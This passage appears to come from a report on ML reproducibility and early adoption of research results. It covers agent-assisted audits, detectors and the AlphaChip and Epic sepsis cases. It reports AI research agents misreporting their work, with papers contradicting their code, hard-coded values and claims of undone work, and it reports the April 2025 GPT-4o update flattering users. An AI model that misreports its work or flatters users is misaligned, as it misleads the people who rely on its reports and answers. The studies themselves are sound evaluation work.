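For 2024 the estimate is 0.86 × 0.64 + 0.33 × 0.27, or about 64%. Papers with private data add nothing to the total. Both rates are very uncertain because they come from very few attempts. The 2024 estimate would be about 35% with both rates at the bottom of their 95% intervals, and about 78% with both at the top.

The estimate also assumes that code shared in 2024 is as useful as the code in those seven attempts. The language model checked only whether a paper mentioned a link to code, not whether the link worked or what it led to, and Iversen and colleagues found that shared code is often incomplete. The direct attempts on 2025 and 2026 papers described earlier all had success rates below 64%, though many of those attempts ran out of time or money. The rise in reproducibility is inferred from the well-established rise in code sharing.

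Checklists may have had little to do with either. Sharing was already rising before NeurIPS introduced its checklist. Coakley and colleagues compared how fast each of the seven items was spreading before and after each conference introduced a checklist or, at ICLR, an optional statement on reproducibility. Items spread faster afterwards in only 15 of the 35 combinations of item and conference, which is no better than chance. Descriptions of hardware were the exception, and their growth at NeurIPS rose from 0.8 to 11.7 percentage points a year.

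This is a fairly weak test of checklists. An item that most papers already include, such as public data, has little room to spread faster, and ICML had only two years of data after its checklist. At NeurIPS, which has had a checklist longest, five of the seven items spread faster, although that could also be chance. The hardware result makes sense, because authors can describe their hardware in a sentence, which takes much less time than tidying up code for release, and they seldom have a reason to hide it.

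### An audit before publication

Documentation cannot include everything that authors know. Raff tried to reproduce 255 papers. Pineau and colleagues point out that he succeeded with 85% when the authors helped and 4% when they did not reply. Authors may have been more willing to help if they knew their results were sound, so the help probably explains only part of the gap. Still, the gap suggests that an auditor should talk to the authors.

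Dong and colleagues built an audit around this idea for STAI-X 2026, a small conference that had accepted 36 papers. It had five steps:

1. The authors filled in a row for every experimental figure and table. They gave the command that produces it, the expected output and running time, how closely a rerun should match, and whether outsiders could reproduce all, part or none of it.
2. An AI agent found the code for each result, compared it with the paper, and ran what it could in 30 minutes. A second agent checked the findings and decided whether the authors needed to do anything.
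3. A human reviewer approved or rejected each request before the authors saw it.
4. The authors repaired their code, supplied missing files or explained why nothing was wrong.
5. The agents checked the response, and a human reviewer decided whether to close the issue. The conference would not publish a paper with an open issue.

Dong and colleagues illustrate the process with an invented example in which a table reports errors of 0.80 and 0.60 for two models. The accompanying script runs without trouble but gives 0.64 and 0.36, the squares of the published figures, because it leaves out a square root. Checking only that the code ran would have missed this fault. The authors in the example correct the script, the agent reruns it, and the reviewer closes the issue.

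The real audit covered 133 figures and tables, and the agent got fresh output for only 48. Three of the 48 needed attention because the output was incomplete or did not match the paper. Of the 85 failed runs, 68 required nothing from the authors, so treating every failed run as a fault would have wrongly blamed the authors in most cases. The most common obstacle was a lack of time or computing power, and the authors had sometimes already disclosed that outsiders could run only part of an experiment.

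The reviewers approved 20 requests about ten papers. Fourteen were about missing code, nine of them in a single paper. All ten teams updated their code, and the reviewers eventually closed all 20 issues. In six cases, the agent recommended closing the issue after confirming that the missing code had arrived, without a full run, so a closed issue did not always mean that anyone had reproduced the result. In another case, the agent wrongly considered some code still missing, and a reviewer found the calculation elsewhere in the authors' files.

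The authors' statements helped the agent but could also lead it to miss problems. Dong and colleagues repeated the audit of those ten papers three times with the completed forms and three times with blank ones. The agent flagged 58% of results as needing action from the authors with the completed forms and 72% with blank ones, presumably because the forms explained some of the apparent faults. For one paper, however, the authors had written that a table came from saved results, and every agent that read this accepted the saved results without checking further. An agent with a blank form traced the numbers to the code that had generated the data and found that the code used a different threshold from the paper's.

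The agent was not entirely consistent either. Given the same forms in three attempts, it flagged 22, 25 and 21 of the 39 results for action. But each audit took less than an hour per paper, so a conference could run several and have a person look at the differences.

MLSys 2026, a conference on machine learning systems, had already used a similar process, according to Dong and colleagues. An agent checked the papers' code, the authors fixed or explained the problems it found, and the agent checked again. For some papers, it read training logs supplied by the authors instead of repeating the training. Reading logs lets an auditor examine experiments that no conference has the resources to rerun, but the auditor has to trust that the logs are complete and come from the right run.

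### Papers written by AI agents

AI agents can now run experiments and write complete papers about them. They leave their code and logs behind, so auditors can compare the text with the work. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reports that in a test called ResearchArena, automated reviewers that read only the manuscripts scored the best agent's papers as highly as the average human submission to ICLR. Reviews that also considered the code and results showed that these scores were too generous.

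*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026) tested nine AI agents on 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics, chemistry and quantum computing. Scientists, nearly all from US national laboratories, each proposed a follow-up to one of their own papers and set the conditions it had to meet. For an integrity check, an AI judge, GPT-6-Astra, compared each agent's paper with its code and logs. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed. The judge found that 90 papers did not match their code, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the records, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not done. None of the papers met all of the scientists' conditions.

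Some of these faults began as ordinary mistakes. One agent planned to test four methods at two problem sizes, but its script included them at only one size. The agent then wrote a program to check for missing experiments, but took the list of experiments from the same script, so the program reported that all 41 runs were complete although four planned runs had never started. The agent missed the error, and nobody could have discovered it from the manuscript.

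*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined the same papers and found that unsupported numbers were usually misattributed rather than fabricated. Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced a sample of numbers to the agents' files by hand and found 53 without proper support. Of these, 47 did appear in the files but belonged to something else. For example, an agent might report the baseline's score as its own method's, or one seed's result as an average over several. After adjusting for how they had drawn the sample, they estimated that 81% of unsupported numbers were misattributed in this way. Such numbers may mislead readers as badly as invented ones, and an auditor who looks only for invented numbers will miss most of the errors.

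The failure rate also depends on the judge. Papers were checked against about 18 integrity criteria on average, and failing any one meant failing the check. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the papers, it passed 12, while GPT-6-Astra had passed six, so most failed under either judge. GPT-6-Astra had also rated its own papers the most honest, which could reflect bias, though Claude Opus 5.5 agreed that OpenAI's agents did best.

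In *FABSCORE*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues used an agent to check 6,978 numerical results and figures from 144 machine learning papers, drawn from several sources including a 2025 conference for papers with AI as the main author. The agent compared each one with the paper's code and ran the code where necessary. It confirmed half of them, could not verify 29%, and classed 21.2% as fabricated. Chen and colleagues define fabrication as any mismatch between the paper and what the code does or produces, so the 21.2% includes unintentional bugs. But in the largest category, the experiment differed from its description, and nearly half of those cases involved simulated or hard-coded values in place of part of the experiment. In one paper, the reported success rate of 85.5% came from a fixed value of 0.85 with random noise added.

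Peer review removed some of the papers that contained fabrications. In the sample from the conference, 59% of accepted papers contained at least one, compared with 82% of rejected papers. AI reviewers, who relied mainly on the text, missed over 85% of the fabrications that the code check had found. Human experts confirmed 142 of the 144 flagged fabrications they examined. They did not search for ones the agent had missed, so the true rate could be higher.

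The rate also varies widely between systems. FARS, the newest in the study, had fabrications in only 0.4% of its results, so the average of 21.2% is a poor guide to any particular system. These studies also don't show that people do better, and SAI's audit of ICML orals, described earlier, found the same kind of fault in human research.

Checking is easier when the right answer is already known. *MLReplicate* (2026) is a benchmark based on outstanding papers from ICML 2025. Agents get an incomplete specification and have to plan the experiments, run them and write the paper. Human experts and automated graders can then compare the outcome with the published work. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* reports that the systems tested were still far from reliable. This type of test measures how well an agent can do research in general, but it does not help a reviewer whose only evidence about a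 new claim is the manuscript.

### Publishing refutations and reproductions

Conferences have few ways to correct a false result after publishing it. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the largest conferences have no editorial board that can retract a paper and generally cannot attach a correction to one. Critics often turn to blogs or social media, which have no peer review. One researcher found that a paper on a new optimizer had used a badly tuned baseline, but left the finding on Twitter, saying that the field would not value a publication about it.

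Schaeffer and colleagues want conferences to review and publish such criticism, and to link it to the original paper. They chose the word "refutations" instead of "reproducibility" because some misleading results are reproducible. For example, several prominent papers predicted that generative models would deteriorate rapidly as they learned from the output of earlier models. In those experiments, each new model learned only from the previous model's output. Critics who trained models on a mixture of real and generated data found little or no deterioration. Some of those critics also helped make the proposal, including David Donoho, whose defence of the field's open, competitive style was discussed earlier.

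Some object that conferences already publish good critiques. Agarwal and colleagues, for example, won an award for showing how unreliable comparisons in reinforcement learning were. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that such papers are harder to get accepted, because reviewers may not care about the work being criticized or may have ties to its authors. Others fear many petty or hostile submissions. The proposed rules would exclude minor complaints and let the original authors respond during the review.

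A more serious worry is that the refutation may be wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of researchers who attacked a defence against altered images, then found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claims. In the ICML 2026 challenge, the organisers withdrew one falsification after discovering that it had compared running times in different units. A mistaken official refutation could do more damage than a mistaken blog post, but it would also get more scrutiny beforehand. That scrutiny needs qualified reviewers, who are already scarce. NeurIPS received over 27,000 submissions in 2025, and a track that demands unusually careful reviewing would compete for the same reviewers.

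NeurIPS has taken a milder step by making the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began at ICLR in 2018, an official track of the conference in 2026. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* explains that reproductions are poorly rewarded because reviewers look for novelty, and promises to value a careful failure to reproduce a result as highly as a confirmation. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* requires a study to be accepted first by TMLR, a journal that reviews papers all year round. Its authors can then present it at the conference in Sydney in December 2026, but it stays in the journal's proceedings and not in those of NeurIPS.

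The journal gives reviewers more time than a conference deadline allows. But the track accepts only studies of papers published since 2025, which excludes most of the older results that people have built on. Someone who finds a method in the conference proceedings may also never learn that a journal has published a refutation of it.

### Badges, and records of work that nobody can rerun

At some conferences in neighbouring fields, volunteers examine papers' code and data and award badges, which is called artifact evaluation. A badge doesn't always mean that the results were reproduced. For EuroSys 2026, a computer systems conference, sysartifacts lists 54 papers with badges for code that is available and works, and only 29 of them also have the badge for reproduced results.

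Baek and Pradel (2026) note in *Artisan* that evaluating artifacts for badges is so laborious that conferences do it only once and only for some papers. A badge does not show whether the code will still run in three years, or whether a company has since withdrawn a model the code needs. *Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation* (2026) cites research that found reviewers had no explicit threshold for acceptance, so their decisions differed between conferences and from year to year. The audit at STAI-X suggests that agents can do much of the evaluation, provided that a person checks their conclusions.

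Badges and audits cannot ensure that an experiment is reproduced if it uses confidential medical records or costs millions of dollars. Coakley and colleagues suggest that sharing should be the default and that authors who cannot share should say why. Pineau and colleagues suggest that researchers with confidential data also report results on a public benchmark. Outsiders can then test the method, but not the result on the confidential data.

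Authors can also release records of their work so that others can verify what happened without repeating it. This is still uncommon in automated research. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems and found that 83% had public code, but only 38% came with the seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

A program can do part of the checking if the records are available. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built one that takes each decimal number in a paper and searches the result files for a value that rounds to it. This search alone would accept about nine in ten misattributed numbers. One paper reported a result of 0.1000, a value that appeared 24 times in the agent's files, but the closest match was a configuration setting. So the program also measures how many words the file entry shares with the sentence or table cell in the paper. It then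 repeats the search with ten slightly different numbers and certifies the original only if it matches better than all of them.

Human annotators checked 85 of the program's certifications and agreed with 78. A certified number can still come from a bad experiment, because a score inflated by data leakage would also appear in the logs. The program certified only about a quarter of the numbers, but the annotators could trace most of the uncertified numbers they checked. A journal that treated every uncertified number as false would therefore usually be wrong.

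## How results enter products before they are broadly tested

Nobody has to wait for an audit or a replication before using a result. A company can build a new technique into a product on the day the preprint appears, and a school can subscribe to a tool whose accuracy only the seller has measured. Some early adoptions turn out well. The outcome depends largely on what the adopter tested and how soon a mistake would be noticed.

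### Routes into use

Results enter products fastest through shared code. An engineer reads a preprint and adds the method to an open-source framework, and every team that uses the framework can then switch it on. Other programmers usually review the code to check that it runs and fits in with the rest, but nobody has to show that the method beats a well-tuned baseline over several random seeds. In the study of reinforcement-learning frameworks described earlier, recent methods were typically added about a month after the preprint, which leaves little time for an independent team to replicate the experiments.

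A laboratory can put the results of its own experiments into a product without publishing them. For example, the developers of a chatbot try several changes to its training, keep the ones that do well on internal tests, and send the result to users as an update. Outsiders can't examine the new version until it is in use. The developers often have no test, with a pass mark set in advance, for ways it might be worse than the old one.

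Teachers or employers may use a research classifier to judge people without external validation, which would test its accuracy on those people. Its developers have measured its accuracy only on a collection of examples, and the people who supplied them may be very different from the people being judged.

Finally, an organisation may buy a system because of its benchmark score. The score measures performance on someone else's tasks, often with settings that the seller chose, and the tasks may be faulty, as many in SWE-bench Verified were. Sellers' figures can also be too favourable. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) contrasts the high benchmark accuracy that vendors of AI-text detectors report with the substantial error rates in independent studies. The buyer would learn more from a trial on a sample of its own work.

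### Time pressure

In April 2025, the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the process, reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers had six months for that model. The newspaper also reported that testers often worked on an earlier checkpoint instead of the version released to the public. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. This is reasonable, since a program can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, but automation speeds up only the tests that somebody has already thought of.

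Updates to existing products come even more often than new models. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in roughly its first year, about one every ten weeks. Customers also switch models quickly. In the 2026 Vercel data described earlier, the half-life of a model in use was about six weeks, so a customer that spent a month testing each new model would use up much of the time before its competitors switched to the next one.

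### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT with one that was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback and reported that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

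OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning, with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down is often a useful sign that something went wrong, but users also tend to like answers that agree with them.

An invented example shows how an extra signal can change what a model learns. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.4 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If feedback has weight $w$ and the main signal has weight $1-w$, the total rewards are

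$$\text{honest: } 0.9 - 0.5w, \qquad \text{flattering: } 0.6 + 0.3w.$$

The honest answer scores higher when $w$ is below 0.375, and above that training favours flattery. OpenAI did not publish its actual weights, but it believes the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thinks they may have caused the problem in combination, which testing each one separately could not have revealed.

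Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some experienced staff who talked to the model informally said it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time and were researching related problems such as emotional reliance. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI also had tests for false statements and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a release.

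The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had been trained partly on the same kind of rating. A good result could show that training had made the answers more popular, but not whether popularity was a good measure of quality. Researchers make a similar mistake when they report the score they used to choose hyperparameters.

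The managers then had to weigh favourable numbers against the testers' unease, and they had no rule set in advance for what to do if the two conflicted. They chose to launch, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

By Sunday 27 April, public use had revealed the model's flattery, which OpenAI had not tested for before release. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

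OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good. It also planned an optional trial phase for some updates, and said it would announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. In its first account, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight and to let users choose between several default personalities.

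OpenAI's two accounts are unusually frank for a company, but they contain no test scores, A/B results or measurements of sycophancy before and after the update. Readers therefore have to trust the explanation, which OpenAI itself called an early assessment. OpenAI's promises also concern its process, which is easier to change than the models' sycophancy. Queen and Zou found that models' tendency to praise whatever the user prefers had grown stronger by 2026.

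### Detectors of AI-written text

Two months after ChatGPT came out, OpenAI released a free classifier that labelled text as likely or unlikely to be written by AI. It published the error rates at the same time in *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023). On a set of difficult English texts, the classifier caught 26% of the AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of the human-written ones.

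If a share $a$ of essays are AI-written and these rates apply, the share of flagged essays that really are AI-written is

$$\frac{0.26a}{0.26a + 0.09(1-a)}.$$

If one essay in ten were AI-written, only 24% of accusations would be correct. The classifier might do better on ordinary essays than on a difficult test set. OpenAI warned against using it as the main basis for a decision, and said that it was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters and much worse in languages other than English. OpenAI withdrew the classifier on 20 July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

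#### Essays by non-native writers

By then, other detectors were in wide use. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested seven of them in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), using 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors were nearly perfect on the American essays but on average flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI-written. All seven flagged 18 of the TOEFL essays, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector, according to Liang's thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which includes the study.

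Many detectors look for low perplexity, which means that a language model can easily predict each next word. AI-written text tends to be predictable, but so does text by people with a limited vocabulary. The 18 essays that every detector flagged had lower perplexity than the others.

The two groups of writers also differed in age, country and task, so comparing them can't establish that vocabulary was the cause. Liang and colleagues therefore had ChatGPT rewrite the TOEFL essays with richer vocabulary. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) reports that the average flag rate fell from 61.3% to 11.6%, even though the essays now contained AI-written wording. Simplifying the vocabulary of the American essays raised their flag rate. This is good evidence that the detectors were responding to style. However, the study was small, and *Who Wrote This?* cautions that the results may not apply to current detectors.

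#### Use in schools

Schools and universities began using AI detectors before better evidence was available. Turnitin, whose plagiarism checker many universities already used, added an AI detector in April 2023. Vanderbilt University switched it off that August, complaining that Turnitin had activated it with less than a day's notice and without explaining how it worked. Vanderbilt had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin the year before, so even the 1% false-positive rate that Turnitin claimed could have meant about 750 wrongly flagged papers.

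Teachers may also misread an AI detector's output. *Who Wrote This?* points out that "98% AI-generated" could mean the probability that AI wrote the essay, the probability that the student used AI at some point, or the share of the text that looks AI-written. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* says that commercial detectors often flag both students who got some help from a language model and students who had it write the entire draft. A school may allow some help but forbid fully generated drafts.

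#### What recent studies find

Some current detectors do much better than those of 2023. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on application essays from before ChatGPT's release, so almost any flag had to be a mistake. Both rarely labelled these essays as AI-written, but they also have a "mixed" label for text that seems partly AI-written. Counting that label as a flag and accepting less confident verdicts from GPTZero raised its false-positive rate about tenfold. Even with a false-positive rate of 1% per essay, up to 5% of honest applicants who each submit five essays would have at least one flagged.

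Other detectors are still very bad. *Style as a Confound* (2026) tested several on academic writing by non-native speakers from 2018 to 2022. Some wrongly flagged under 1% of the texts, while others wrongly flagged nearly all of the same texts.

Detectors also perform poorly in languages their developers did not design them for. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested popular free detectors on Kazakh. One flagged 81.4% of human-written passages and rated human text as more AI-like than AI text, so reversing its answers would have made it more accurate. Another flagged a third of student reports and essays, and 87.6% of human-written 50-word excerpts. Other detectors, with thresholds set using human-written Kazakh text, flagged 0.6% to 1.4% of new human text but missed much of the AI text.

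Liang and colleagues' results therefore do not prove that no detector works, and GPTZero's results on American applications are not evidence about a free detector in Kazakhstan. A school can find out how often a detector would falsely accuse its own students by running it on essays from before ChatGPT, with the labels and threshold it plans to use. Finding out how much AI text the detector misses requires a separate test. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) opposes outright bans, but recommends that institutions agree on how to use detectors instead of leaving it to individual teachers.

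### The chip-placement dispute

Before a company can manufacture a chip, its engineers have to decide where each part goes. The large blocks, called macros, include memory and processor cores. Their positions affect the chip's wire length, power use and speed. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, *Nature*, June 2021) reported that reinforcement learning could produce a layout in under six hours that was as good as or better than those of human engineers on all the main measures.

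The method, now called AlphaChip, places macros one at a time on a grid. It then estimates the layout's quality from wire length, density and congestion, and training rewards layouts with better estimated quality. The team trained it on 20 blocks from Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, then tested it on other blocks. It beat two automatic methods, RePlAce and simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a layout and occasionally accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck.

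By August 2020, ten months before the *Nature* paper, Google's engineers had sent ten AlphaChip layouts to be manufactured in a TPU, according to *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024). Later TPUs used 15 and then 25 layouts. The blocks were confidential, so outsiders could not repeat the *Nature* paper's main comparison.

#### Attempts to match the result

A second group at Google found that an improved version of simulated annealing beat the method. Google did not let the group publish, and an internal committee decided that the group's experiments did not support the group's conclusions. In 2023, Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the missing parts of Google's public code and also got better results from annealing than from Google's method.

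Goldie and colleagues objected that the San Diego team had not followed the published method. They said the team had skipped the training on earlier chips, used 26 processes to collect experience instead of 512, and stopped some runs too early. The team's test designs also used older manufacturing technology. These were serious objections, because a learning method that has not been trained on earlier chips is at a disadvantage.

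Cheng, Kahng and colleagues therefore ran a new study, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a journal accepted in 2025. This time they started from the pre-trained model that Google had released in 2024, used 256 processes to collect data, trained for twice as long as suggested and added designs for newer technology. They compared the layouts after a commercial program had finished the wiring.

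Annealing gave shorter wires than AlphaChip on seven of nine combinations of design and technology. AlphaChip was better on one measure of timing in six cases according to the text, but only five according to the results table. A commercial program from Cadence gave shorter wires than AlphaChip on all nine. On one large design, AlphaChip took 64 hours with eight graphics chips, annealing took 11 hours on ordinary processors, and the commercial program took 20 minutes.

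The timing results are also very noisy. Cheng and colleagues trained AlphaChip from scratch nine times on one design, and the standard deviation of the timing measure was more than half its average. Three runs with the same seed gave −164, −228 and −355, where closer to zero is better. A narrow win on timing in a single run is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

This case shows the difference between reproduction and replication more clearly than most. On the one test design that Google had made public, the San Diego team obtained a cost of 0.761 with the pre-trained model, slightly better than Google's own 0.787, so they had evidently got the software to work. But annealing, the older method, reached 0.750. The team therefore reproduced AlphaChip's performance without confirming that it was better than annealing.

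Cheng and colleagues could not test Google's confidential chip blocks, though, and AlphaChip may do better on those. As of November 2025, they knew of no outside team that had published a success with AlphaChip.

#### The journal's response

In September 2023, *Nature* attached a note to the paper saying that its performance claims were in question, and began an investigation with a second round of peer review. Kahng retracted the favourable commentary he had written on the paper for the same issue. In September 2024, *Nature* published an addendum by the original authors and removed the note. Goldie and colleagues quote an editor as telling them that "there is little that actually needs correcting".

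Markov (2024), in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, argues that the addendum resolved none of the main concerns. He accuses the original authors of selective reporting and other misconduct, which they deny. They point out that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software, and that his article didn't disclose that he had helped write the unpublished Google critique. His article now carries a notice that the publisher is investigating its content and disclosures. Kahng also had an interest, since he helped develop RePlAce, one of the methods the *Nature* paper claimed to beat.

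*Nature*'s decision suggests that its editors found no reason to retract the paper. It does not show which method makes better layouts, because the investigation did not give outsiders access to the confidential blocks or produce a public comparison on other designs.

### Whether use inside a company can replace replication

Google's best argument is that it would not put inferior layouts into its own chips. The TPU is a multi-billion-dollar project, and Goldie and colleagues say it took them a long time to persuade its engineers to use the method. The method's growing use over several TPU generations suggests that those engineers were satisfied. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* describes the layouts as superhuman.

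Goldie and colleagues also describe a comparison from May 2020 in which engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks without knowing which method had produced each layout. Seven experts then reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial program by 13 to 4 and another by 15 to 1, with the rest tied. If the methods were equally good and the blocks independent, chance would produce a result at least as uneven as 13 to 4 about one time in 20, and one at least as uneven as 15 to 1 about one time in 2,000.

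This comparison is much better evidence than use alone, because it includes the alternatives. But Google has not published the layouts, and says the software licences forbid public comparisons. Nobody outside Google can check how the engineers set up the commercial programs, which matters because researchers have often tuned baselines badly.

The use of a method in a product shows only that the method is good enough for the user. Markov suggests that Google may have chosen blocks that do not limit a chip's speed, as companies often try out their own tools where little can go wrong. He has no direct evidence of this, and Goldie and colleagues call the idea absurd. But even if every block was important, the chips would also have worked with slightly better layouts, and Google's customers would not have known whether such layouts were possible.

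Both sides could be partly right. Markov points out that pre-training seems to help most when it uses earlier versions of the same design. Google revises its TPUs repeatedly, so the method might be useful there and still perform worse than annealing on an unfamiliar design. That would justify Google's use of the method, but not the broader claim that reinforcement learning had overtaken existing methods of chip design.

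Internal use can be enough evidence for the company itself if it compares the method with good alternatives on its own work. For anyone else, it is only a reason to run a trial. Google could make its evidence far more useful to outsiders by publishing AlphaChip results on the public designs, which critics have requested for years. After the 2024 release, Markov still told Communications of the ACM that the method was no better than annealing.

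### Muon, a fast adoption that largely worked

The optimizer Muon also went from an informal experiment to expensive industrial use within a year, but other people could test it at each step. An optimizer usually changes a matrix of weights far more in some directions than in others. If $M$ is the matrix of planned changes, it can be written as

$$M = U\Sigma V^{\top},$$

where $U$ and $V$ contain the directions and $\Sigma$ the size of the change in each one. Muon replaces $M$ with approximately $UV^{\top}$, which makes all the sizes about equal, so the model also learns from directions that other optimizers nearly ignore. It does this with a few matrix multiplications, because computing $U$ and $V$ exactly would be too slow.

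Keller Jordan and collaborators introduced the Muon optimizer in late 2024 through a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. They described it in a blog post that December, without first submitting it to a conference. The contest still provided a check that many conference papers lack, because entrants published their code and logs, and each record became the baseline for the next entrant, who had a strong incentive to tune it well.

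The blog post left open whether Muon would work on much larger models. In February 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported that it did, after two changes to control the size of the weights and updates. Moonshot trained a model with 16 billion parameters and estimated that Muon needed about half as much computation as AdamW. When Moonshot scaled up further, some internal values grew dangerously large, so it added another correction before training Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model released that July.

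The speedup was probably smaller than the early figures, since Wen and colleagues found that such optimizers had only a small advantage over a well-tuned AdamW at the largest model size they tested. Moonshot's experience also shows that the original version was not ready for the largest models. But Muon did work, and the company found the problems before they could ruin its main training run.

An optimizer is fairly safe to adopt early. If it fails, the training loss usually shows this within hours or days, and the company that took the risk pays for the wasted computing. Other failures can be harder to detect, or can harm people who did not take the risk. OpenAI's flattering model scored well on the measures the company was watching, and a student wrongly flagged by a detector may be unable to prove the mistake.

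## Medical tools used before independent validation

Hospitals keep records of who turned out to be ill, so researchers can check a medical tool's predictions after it is in use. This is harder in most other fields. A teacher who relies on an AI detector, for example, seldom learns for certain whether a flagged student cheated. Medicine also has one of the most thoroughly studied cases of a model that hundreds of institutions adopted before outsiders had measured its accuracy.

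### Accuracy and the frequency of disease

Validation studies usually report sensitivity, specificity and the AUC. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients that the tool flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the illness that it does not flag. Both depend on the threshold at which the tool raises an alert, since a lower threshold flags more ill patients but also more healthy ones. The AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds, and is the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one.

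A nurse who sees an alert wants to know how likely it is to be right. This probability, called the positive predictive value, depends heavily on how common the disease is, just as the share of an AI-text detector's flags that are correct depends on how many of the essays are AI-written. Suppose a tool has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and two hospitals each use it on 1,000 patients.

| | 7% of patients ill | 2% of patients ill |
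|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 70 | 20 |
| Ill patients flagged | 56 | 16 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 93 | 98 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 38% | 14% |

The tool is equally good at both hospitals, but six in seven alerts at the second one are false, so staff there may reasonably start to ignore the alerts. A developer who tests a model at a specialist hospital, where the disease is common, can therefore report a figure that is accurate there but far too high for most customers.

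In practice, sensitivity and specificity change between hospitals too, because the patients, the equipment and the habits of the staff differ.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. One in three patients who die in a US hospital has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often cannot be sure a patient has sepsis while it is developing.

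More than half of US hospitals keep their patient records in software from Epic Systems. In 2018 Epic released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 and updates the score several times an hour. Epic had developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and told customers that its AUC was between 0.76 and 0.83. Hospitals that already had Epic's software could add the model easily, and hundreds did.

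#### The Michigan study

In June 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others at the University of Michigan published an external validation of Epic's sepsis model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They examined 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. The model's AUC was 0.63, well below the range Epic had reported.

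The hospital raised an alert at a score of 6 or more. At that threshold, the model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). It flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total, and 843 of those (about 12%) involved sepsis, so staff would have had to check eight flagged patients to find one case. If they had reassessed patients at every alert, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would have needed 109 checks per case, according to Healthcare Innovation.

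The model also added little to what doctors already knew. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly. Of the patients it missed, 60% received antibiotics promptly, and about 680 had neither an alert nor prompt treatment.

#### Why Epic's figures were higher

Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. A model developed this way learns to predict the cases that doctors notice, at about the time they notice them.

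The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, much like the model in the study mentioned earlier that predicted high blood pressure partly from the use of blood-pressure drugs. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the score can rise in response, and this counts as a successful prediction even though the doctor already suspected sepsis.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered. They took 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital and calculated the AUC three times, using fewer of the model's predictions each time:

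- With every prediction up to the patient's discharge, the AUC was 0.87.
- With only the predictions made before the patient met the definition of sepsis, it was 0.62.
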